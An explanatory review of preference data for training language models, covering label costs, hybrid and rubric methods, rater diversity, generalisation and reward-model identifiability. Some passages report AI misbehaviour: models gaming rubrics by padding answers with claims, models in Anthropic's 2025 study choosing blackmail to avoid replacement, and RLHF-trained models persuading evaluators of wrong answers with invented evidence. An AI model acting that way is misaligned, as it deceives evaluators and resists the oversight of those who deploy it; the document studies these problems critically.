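Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The machine figure used the price of GPT-4 in 2023, and the human figure used Google's list price for reading about 300 words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar ratio, with human comparisons at $2 to $5 and language-model ones ten times cheaper, but cites no source for these figures.

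The cost gap is wider for longer material and careful human work. A HelpSteer3-Preference comparison contains about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens, the word fragments that language model companies charge by. Having GPT-4 read it twice, with 500 tokens of instructions and a short written explanation each time, would cost about $0.13 at the same prices. Labeling 100,000 comparisons this way would cost $13,000, compared with about $1.5 million for general human raters.

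#### How the trained models compared

Lee and colleagues trained one set of policies on human labels and another on machine labels, then asked people to judge the outputs. Each win rate in the table is measured against a starting model trained only by imitation.

| Task and measure | Human labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: win rate | 64% | 63% |
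| Harmless conversation: share of responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two kinds of policy directly. Both kinds wrote longer summaries than the starting model. After a correction for length, their win rates for summaries fell but stayed close, at 61% and 59%.

The third row favours machine labels, but it covers only harmlessness. A model that refused every request would score 100%, and Lee and colleagues did not report whether these responses were also helpful.

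The similar results are surprising, because the reward models trained on machine labels were worse at predicting human choices. On summaries they were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. On helpful conversation the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that this accuracy is an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness in training. Both sets of reward models may also have learned the same obvious preferences, and people judging the results overall may have missed the finer differences.

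Lee and colleagues also found that their largest judge model agreed with human choices on summaries 78% of the time, while earlier estimates put agreement between people at 73% to 77%. This comparison makes the judge look better than it was, because its test included only pairs on which the human rater had felt confident, which are probably easier.

#### Errors that a machine judge passes on

Raters in a large group have different biases, some of which cancel out. If one model supplies every label, its biases affect the whole dataset, and asking it repeatedly does not remove them. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 separately reasoned judgements from the same model, agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

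The judge also made factual mistakes. It rejected one summary for a claim that wasn't in it, that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college. Policies trained on machine labels sometimes wrote less fluent summaries, while training on human labels produced policies that sometimes invented details, such as the writer's age. In a blind test on 70 examples, the two sets of summaries did not differ significantly in quality. Lee and colleagues still recommend trained human experts for fields such as medicine and law, where a bias passed from judge to policy could do serious harm.

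Machine labels do not widen coverage by themselves. Lee and colleagues' judge labelled prompts and responses from existing human datasets. But at these prices a developer can afford to label far more prompts, and even to have the judge score every response the policy writes during training. Lee and colleagues tried scoring responses during training, using a small judge that rated each one from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's comparisons.

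Having a judge score every response avoids relying on a reward model trained only on early responses. The judge must still score later responses accurately, and its low price doesn't show that it does.

### Dividing the work between people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer could pay people to label only the comparisons where human labels add most. Simply pooling human and machine labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting policy was no better than one trained on human labels alone.

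*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a more selective approach from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The researchers collected more than 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both people and GPT-4. They made many datasets that used the human label for some comparisons and GPT-4's for the rest, and trained a reward model on each. They then fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's test score from which kinds of comparison used the human label. This let them search many other mixtures without training a model on each one.

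The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of comparisons and scored higher than a dataset labelled entirely by people. For 100,000 general comparisons at $15 each, that mixture would cut the cost of human labels from $1.5 million to about $555,000. A developer would first have to pay for both human and machine labels on a sample to fit the formula. Miranda reports similar patterns on other datasets.

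Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complicated requests. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need a human label, while very complicated ones may be just as hard for people as for models.

The test score came from RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models. Liu and colleagues examined 31 leading open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench above about 80% did not reliably carry over to other tests. The mixture is therefore known to be best only on RewardBench, and a developer with other goals might need a different mixture. Routing also adds no new prompts unless the developer spends the savings on them.

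#### A small human set and millions of machine labels

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI used a small amount of careful human work to guide large-scale machine labelling. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Many already had labels from language models, and the quality varied widely.

People first checked a small set of comparisons. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues then trained a reward model and looked for its mistakes on the human-checked set. For each mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. Several language models labelled these, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about 1 million comparisons.

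The remaining work needed no people. Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model only on the human-checked data. They kept a public comparison if its label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. In total, they kept 26 million comparisons.

The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% across seven tests. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. Liu and colleagues then took discarded comparisons, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added them to the training data. This raised the average to 88.6%, which suggests that many of the original public labels were reversed.

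The human contribution was small but important. In tests on the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Human-checked examples in the prompt improved the language models' filtering by a further 0.9 points.

Human labels also helped more when raters had more information and better tools. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when raters also had a language model's notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. Much of the value of human labels in this project therefore came from checking, which takes time. These tests used language models from early 2025 or before, and stronger AI judges might need less human help.

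The method widens coverage within the public data by finding the kinds of comparison that the reward model gets wrong and adding more of them. But it can only find weaknesses that show up in the human-checked set, and can only add comparisons that are already in public datasets.

### Writing the criteria once

With a rubric, people describe what a good response contains instead of judging the responses themselves. An expert writes one rubric for each prompt, and a language model checks every response against it. Lambert describes this as a later use of the AI judges that first produced cheap comparisons. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with no single correct answer.

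*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is

(weights of the good criteria met + sizes of the weights of the bad criteria avoided) / (total size of all weights)

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and −2 for recommending a specific drug dose. Totals can range from −2 to 8 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a response that advises urgent care, asks nothing and recommends no dose scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check of a maths answer is the simplest case of such a rubric, with only one criterion.

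#### What a rubric costs and covers

Writing a good rubric takes a long time. In the 凤凰网 feature, a retail expert had to write a request that a model would fail and the material for grading it. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Under that pressure, she began asking chatbots how to make her requests harder, which the data company prohibits.

An eight-hour rubric task costs $1,080 if the expert is paid $90 an hour and the vendor takes a third of the price. A specialist comparison costs about $170. A budget of $1 million would therefore buy rubrics for about 930 prompts, or one comparison on each of about 5,900 prompts. A rubric can be used to grade any number of responses to its prompt, including those of future models, whereas a comparison covers two responses. For the same money, expert rubrics cover more responses to each prompt but fewer prompts.

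Developers can reduce this cost by having models write the rubrics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models propose criteria for each prompt, and a further step merges them into one list. A program checks criteria with a definite answer, such as a time or a multiple-choice letter, and a language model judges the others. Covering new prompts is then cheap, but the criteria include only what the models identify as important.

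Human labels can still be used to check machine-made ones. *RightDiff* (2026) had a large language model compare two responses, write a rubric for the pair and reach a verdict, then discarded the result if it contradicted the label already in the dataset. This removes many of the model's mistakes, but it also removes the cases where people noticed something the model missed, which may be the most useful ones to learn from. One of the project's datasets needed no judge because it pairs working programs with copies that had bugs deliberately inserted, so the better version is known in advance.

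#### Satisfying the list without improving the answer

A rubric can fail if the model misapplies a criterion or the list omits something important. Training on an incomplete list can make a model worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge using the rubrics preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's response on 78.4%.

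About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded particular content, such as a statement about how blood volume changes in pregnancy. The trained model learned to write longer answers full of claims. It met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but its answers became less concise and less accurate. A person comparing two whole answers could have penalised a false claim that no criterion mentioned.

Experts can add rubric criteria against padding and false claims, but they have to anticipate each problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that rubrics fixed before training do not guard against a policy that exploits them, and that rubrics updated during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown. It proposes simulating the exploitation before training and repairing the rubric where it fails, which protects against the exploits found in the simulation.

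*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone. It also reports that expert-written rubrics for complicated instructions improved the results of models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on AI agent tests that were not used in training. This is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond the labelled prompts, but those tests may still depend mainly on following detailed instructions, the skill those rubrics trained.

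## What do preference datasets leave out, and how do trained models behave there?

Public preference datasets mostly record what a small group of people, working in English, thought of short written answers to chat requests. Models trained on such data can do well on requests that it barely covers, such as instructions in French or questions about code. They do worse when the data contains no responses of the kind a user wants, or when the language is rare. Disputed evidence also suggests that when raters cannot check an answer, training makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. Buying cheaper labels for the same prompts and responses does not fill these gaps.

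The data behind the leading commercial models is mostly secret. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how that data was collected. The evidence therefore comes from published datasets and older papers, and a company's private data may cover more.

Two public projects tried to widen the range of raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and then released Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The table compares these datasets with three others.

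| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 | rankings for 33,000 prompts | under 4% |
| Anthropic's early assistant (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | over 6,400 | 40,476 | about 20% |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

### People

The raters for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. Their most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

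Ouyang and colleagues point out that they helped shape the labels by writing the raters' instructions and answering their questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers also shaped the labels by supplying the prompts, and the company had admitted these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers think this process aligns a model with a specific group of people rather than with human values in general.

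Using a small group of raters does little harm if most other people would choose the same responses. In one test, labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. But the new labellers came from the same hiring companies as the original ones. GPT-3 also often did not follow the instruction at all, so a wide range of people would probably have preferred InstructGPT.

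#### What PRISM found

Kirk and colleagues looked for disagreement on topics where it was most likely. In late 2023 they asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something that reflected the participant's values, and two were about a subject that divides people in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings.

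The models' rankings changed with the raters and the topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not on ordinary ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

Some of these shifts in ranking are noise. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, the rankings varied so much that any of the top ten models had a fair chance of coming first. Each regional group is only part of the 1,500 people, so a shift of a few places there could also be due to chance.

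A further experiment tested what happens when one group picks the model that everyone must use. The researchers drew a sample of people, found the model they rated highest, and measured how much others liked it. Smaller samples more often picked a model that the wider population liked less. Samples of 100 men tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Samples of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the US population as a whole slightly better than those picked by representative samples of the same size, but suited people who were not white less well, which an average over all users would hide.

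No model suited most people. Participants in the US sample preferred the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared beside three other randomly chosen models, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

People agreed much more about facts than about values. Participants rated how important various qualities were on a scale from 0 to 100, and factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness received average scores of 86 to 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and individual answers varied widely. A narrow group of raters is therefore probably a smaller problem for a question about chemistry than for one about religion or abortion.

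Everyone in PRISM spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, so it may understate how much the world's users differ. PRISM also compared existing models, so differences in the rankings show that raters want different things, but not how a model trained on their choices would behave.

#### When the responses are too alike

Zhang and colleagues tested whether preference data could teach a model to serve people with different values, and found that the responses raters choose between were an obstacle.

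For example, a user might tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, raters can choose only among those, so the dataset will contain nothing about the preference for religious answers, even if more religious raters are recruited.

The researchers used two scales from a long-running international survey of values, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. They prepared three responses that differed in values for each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. The market research company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20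 of the prompts and, for each, picked a favourite from the three prepared responses and one ordinary response from a Llama model.

People in every country differed more widely than the 21 models that the researchers tested. When the models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of participants had scores within the models' range.

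This figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis excluded every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama response, and someone who often chose it may have been content with what models already write. Each person's score on a scale is also based on only about seven choices. A participant who clicked at random would score near the middle, outside the models' range, and so be counted as someone whose values the models fail to match.

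When a model wrote four separate responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and security-minded values 30% of the time. Making word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values, because a model can phrase the same outlook in many ways.

Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for security-minded ones when the researchers asked one model to write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The models could evidently express these values, but they rarely did by default.

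To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues paired the prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses. One set came from a single Llama model answering independently each time, one was PRISM's original set from 21 models, and one came from the same Llama model writing diverse responses together. They used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who consistently favoured a particular value, then trained Llama models on its choices using DPO, reinforcement learning and imitation of the chosen responses.

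Models trained on either set of independent responses beat the originals only about half the time when GPT-4o judged which better reflected the value. Models trained on the diverse responses won about 70% to 90% of the time. Varied responses from one model were more useful for training than separate responses from 21 models. GPT-4o made mistakes, and it judged both the training data and the results, but this was true under all three conditions, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

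Community Alignment uses this method. It has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single question, which the datasets with one label per prompt cannot show. Its raters come from only five countries, and the experiments covered only two dimensions of value. A developer who wanted to cover humour, politeness or attitudes to risk would have to check that the responses varied in those ways too.

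### Languages

The older datasets are mostly in English. Wang and colleagues compare eight general-purpose datasets released between April 2022 and December 2024. Only Open Assistant includes other languages, and it is mostly English and Spanish.

HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,063 multilingual comparisons in 13 languages. Chinese accounts for 30% of them and Indonesian for 2% (about 170). None are in Hindi, Arabic, Bengali or any African language. Community Alignment covers Hindi, French, Italian and Portuguese, but most of the world's languages appear in neither dataset.

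This matters less if what a model learns from English comparisons also applies in other languages, and there is early evidence that some of it does. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story prompts. InstructGPT wrote the story, although very little of its training data was in French.

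InstructGPT's training carried over only partly to other languages, and the model often answered in English even when the instruction was not in English. The researchers illustrated its abilities with chosen examples and did not measure how often it succeeded. RLHF also made the model worse than GPT-3 at translating French to English, and mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into this training recovered only part of the loss.

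One plausible explanation is that GPT-3 had learned French from its original training text, and the English comparisons taught it to carry out requests. If so, the benefit should shrink in languages that the model knows poorly. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites research showing severe drops in performance in languages with little training text. It also warns that basic grammatical failures can distort tests in these languages. A bad answer may mean that the model knows the language poorly, that its preference training did not carry over, or both, so more preference data would address only part of the problem.

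*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training in English alone does not ensure safe behaviour in other languages.

Newer datasets address some known faults. InstructGPT's most visible weakness was answering in the wrong language, and Wang and colleagues told their multilingual raters to mark down any response that did this. But their multilingual prompts are older than their general ones. They come from conversations people had with ChatGPT before April 2023, when models were weaker in languages other than English and users may have asked for simpler things.

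Language also affects the values in a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English. In Hindi, some models gave noticeably more traditional answers. Raters who compare English responses may therefore be choosing from a range of answers that the same model does not give in another language.

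### Kinds of task

InstructGPT's training prompts show what early customers wanted from a language model. About 46% were requests to generate text, such as a story. Another 12% were open questions, 11% brainstorming and 8% chat. The rest included rewriting, summarising, classifying and extracting information. No category covered using a tool, such as searching a database or sending an email.

The mix of tasks had a large effect on the trained model. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. These collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

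A version of GPT-3 without InstructGPT's preference training also did slightly better than the models trained on a million examples. It had only learned to imitate labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts, so a small amount of data about the right tasks helped more than a large amount about other tasks.

Gaps can also appear within ordinary English chat. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and described several. The researchers suspect the model accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one.

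HelpSteer3-Preference covers a broader and more recent set of tasks. Code, in 14 programming languages, makes up 22% of its comparisons, and science and mathematics make up 12%. But Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so the dataset contains little guidance on when a model should refuse. Its conversations average 3.5 turns, longer than in the previous version, though the raters still judge only the last response.

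#### From chat to agents

An AI agent, unlike a chatbot, might read a file, run a command, look at the result and decide what to do next, repeating this many times before it finishes. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode ended after a single response, so nothing the model wrote affected its next input.

Comparisons of chat responses can teach an agent to be polite or follow instructions, but they contain little about whether to delete a file without asking, or what to do after finding a password that nobody meant to share. In such cases, how good an action is depends on what the agent already knows and what happens afterwards.

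Human comparisons of whole agent runs would be expensive. Suppose a run has 50 steps of 1,000 characters each. Two such runs would take over an hour to read at the speed used in the earlier cost estimate. A specialist earning $90 an hour would cost about $100 per comparison, before the vendor's share and any time spent checking the results. Automatic checks are cheaper, but a program that checks only whether the agent reached its goal may miss harm done along the way.

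In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In some scenarios, the company planned to replace the model or had goals that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Some models chose harmful actions, including blackmail. The researchers had contrived the scenarios so that a harmful act was one of the few ways for the model to avoid replacement or achieve its goal. The study therefore shows that chat-trained models can act this way, but it is poor evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. It also does not establish that missing preference data was the cause.

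#### Does RLHF carry over better than imitation?

Code, like French, was rare in InstructGPT's training data, but the model could reliably answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general notion of following instructions. Their examples do not show whether RLHF was responsible, because the model had also learned by imitating written answers.

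*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained only by imitation with models that had also gone through RLHF. (The lead author is Robert Kirk. Hannah Rose Kirk led PRISM.) All the models were based on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged each response against a reference answer.

In one test, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. In another, models trained to follow simple instructions received a more varied set of instructions, and then harder ones with several steps that built on each other.

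The RLHF models gave better responses than the imitation models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but it is less clear whether their quality held up better when the inputs changed. Both kinds of model lost about the same amount of quality when the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles, and again on the varied instructions. The RLHF models lost much less only on the multi-step instructions, which were the largest change.

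This is encouraging for chatbots, whose users often ask for things that no labeller anticipated. But the results come from small models, and even the hardest test used written English instructions with a written answer, so they provide little evidence about agents that take actions.

RLHF also made the responses less varied. Each summarising model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the imitation model's. Its summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, which suggests that it tended to write in one style whatever the post. Strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its more varied starting point, reduced both quality and variety.

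This loss of variety could make the next round of preference data worse. Raters who compare on-policy responses will see less varied options, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model can learn little from responses that all share one outlook.

Later work on reasoning tasks supports part of this account. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Both reduced the variety of answers, but reinforcement learning reduced it much more. The model trained with reinforcement learning also left more problems unsolved after many attempts.

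Other studies question whether imitation is the weaker method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that imitation could match or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. Imitation's usual failures came largely from training with the same wording in every prompt, and varying the wording removed much of the problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) shows theoretically that, in a simplified setting, imitation works on new problems when the training data contains enough examples of the solution methods they need.

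Neither study used preference data, so the two do not overturn Kirk and colleagues' results for chat, but they suggest that part of RLHF's advantage could arise because the imitation data was narrow. A developer who wants a model to handle new requests may gain as much from more varied examples as from a different training method.

### Tasks that raters cannot judge well

Preference datasets tend to leave out the hardest examples. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for and prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Wang and colleagues' specialists could judge harder prompts, but no rater could use a language model for help. These rules probably make the remaining labels more accurate, but the labels cover fewer of the tasks where people most need a capable model.

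If raters label tasks that are too hard for them, the labels may reward answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such signals affects a model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure correctness and human approval separately.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers. It picked one and argued for it, and a person then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program and a student had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and they earned more for correct decisions.

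The researchers trained two models for the reading task. One used a general reward model based on people's choices between chatbots on a public website. The other used a reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
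|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward model, people were wrong more often than chance. They had not become less careful, since readers used the full three minutes before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

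After RLHF, the models' errors were harder to detect. Before it, a model arguing for a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Their programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed the official ones.

Much of the difficulty came from the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The people who supplied the correct answers had no time limit. Paying for more time would therefore have solved part of the problem in this task, but it would not do so in a task where the experts themselves are unsure.

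#### A challenge to the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models could not recognise one, so training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument.

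They noticed the fault because their own copies of the trained model each chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model that could handle longer text, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

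The large difference between those two runs suggests that RLHF can teach a model to be right when the model and its judge have the information they need. This difference weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, since few developers would knowingly withhold that information from both. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design and reflects how people evaluate answers, but their paper does not mention this.

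The original experiment may still be informative about tasks where the judge lacks the evidence to check an answer. A rater who reads a summary of a long legal file without opening the file is in a similar position. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They dispute how large the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

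They did not repeat the human part of the study, the programming task or the version with the specific reward model. So it is still unclear how much more convincing a model's wrong answers become when it trains with full information on questions that raters struggle to check.

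## What can be learned about cases the labels do not cover?

A comparison provides information about a new case only if something links that case to the ones people judged. The link can be a chain of further comparisons, or an assumption about which responses are alike and how. Preference datasets contain almost no chains, so reward models depend on assumptions, most of which come from the language model's original training on text. When the link is weak, a single wrong label can lead to a bad choice, and errors on familiar responses can grow many times over on unfamiliar ones.

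### Chains of comparisons

Suppose a prompt has four responses, two short and two long. Raters compare the short ones with each other and the long ones with each other, thousands of times. These comparisons determine the difference in score between the two short responses and between the two long ones. But raising or lowering both long scores by the same amount would not change any prediction about the judged pairs, so the comparisons do not show whether the long responses are better than the short ones.

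More comparisons of the same kind would not help with cases the labels do not cover. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well.

Comparing a short response with a long one would connect the two groups, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that connection alone is not always enough for a finite estimate. If the long response wins the only such comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss on it keeps falling as the gap between the groups' scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the exact condition for a single finite answer, which Ford proved in 1957: for every way of dividing the responses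 into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten one in the other.

Public rankings of chatbots meet this condition easily. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 for each model. In preference data for training, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses in isolated pairs. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons, or a few million for 200,000 responses.

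Labelers almost never compare responses to different prompts, but this does little harm by itself. A policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt, so an error that raises all their scores equally doesn't matter. Isolated pairs are a more serious problem because they provide no basis for scoring a new response.

Sports analysts predict a new team's strength from facts such as its players and funding. Reward models similarly use features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text of the prompt and response. Two responses that nobody compared can be linked through features they share with responses that people did compare. Sun and colleagues add that features can link any two responses, so they see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt.

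### A response nobody judged

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a small example that shows both the danger and the value of relying on features. Each of four possible responses is scored by a weighted sum of three features, and the true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

Suppose the first feature marks an answer in the wrong language and the second marks an answer that cites a source, though the paper gives the features no meaning. An answer then loses 1 point for being in the wrong language and gains 0.1 for citing a source. The third feature is zero for all four responses, so its weight has no effect on their scores.

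All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C. Nobody judges D, the best response. The table shows the scores that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting would produce, given enough comparisons of A and B to estimate the value of a source accurately.

| Response | Features | True score | Estimate if C beats B | Estimate if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong language, source | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
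| B: wrong language, no source | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| C: right language, no source | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: right language, source | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The method limits the size of the weights. Without that limit, the single comparison of B and C would make the estimate of the first weight infinite.

C is better than B by 1 point, but the Bradley–Terry formula still gives B a 27% chance of winning. If B wins, the fitted model rewards the wrong language and picks A, which is 1 point worse than D. The average loss is therefore about 0.27 points, and collecting a million more comparisons of A and B would not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for a dataset of any size.

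Having raters compare B and C directly would fix this cheaply. With 11 comparisons, the majority would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

The estimate for D is correct in both columns, even though no rater saw D. Subtracting B's features from A's gives (0, 1, 0), and so does subtracting C's from D's. Every comparison of A and B, both in the wrong language, therefore also measures how much better D is than C, although C and D are in the right language. A source raises the chance of winning only to 52.5%, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons to distinguish that reliably from a coin toss.

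The scoring rule assumes that a source adds the same value to an answer in any language. If raters valued a source more in an answer they could read, the estimate for D would be too low, and nothing in the dataset would reveal the error.

A simulation by Song and colleagues shows the same dependence on a larger scale. They described 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model made the policy more likely to produce it. The responses that had won comparisons became less likely, which was correct because a better one was available.

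They then removed the features, so that each response was unrelated to the others. With 500 responses and comparisons among only half of them, DPO still made the unjudged responses more likely on average. The comparisons now gave no information about which of the unjudged responses were good, so DPO could favour bad ones.

### Acting on the lowest plausible score

Pessimism means choosing the response whose lowest plausible score is highest, instead of the one with the highest estimated score. The method calculates this lowest score by subtracting a penalty from the estimate, and the penalty is larger when fewer comparisons measured the relevant difference in features. In the example, the penalty is roughly k/√m, where m is the number of those comparisons and k sets the level of caution.

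Suppose raters compare A and B 10,000 times, and B then wins its only comparison with C. With k = 2, the penalty is about 2 points for A and B, because their estimates depend on that single comparison. The penalty is 0.02 for D and zero for C, because scores are measured relative to C. The lowest plausible scores are −0.54 for A, −0.64 for B, 0 for C and 0.08 for D, so the method picks D despite the misleading label.

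More caution can delay the right choice. With k = 20, D's penalty is 0.2, and the method picks C until there are more than 40,000 comparisons of A and B. That mistake loses only 0.1 points.

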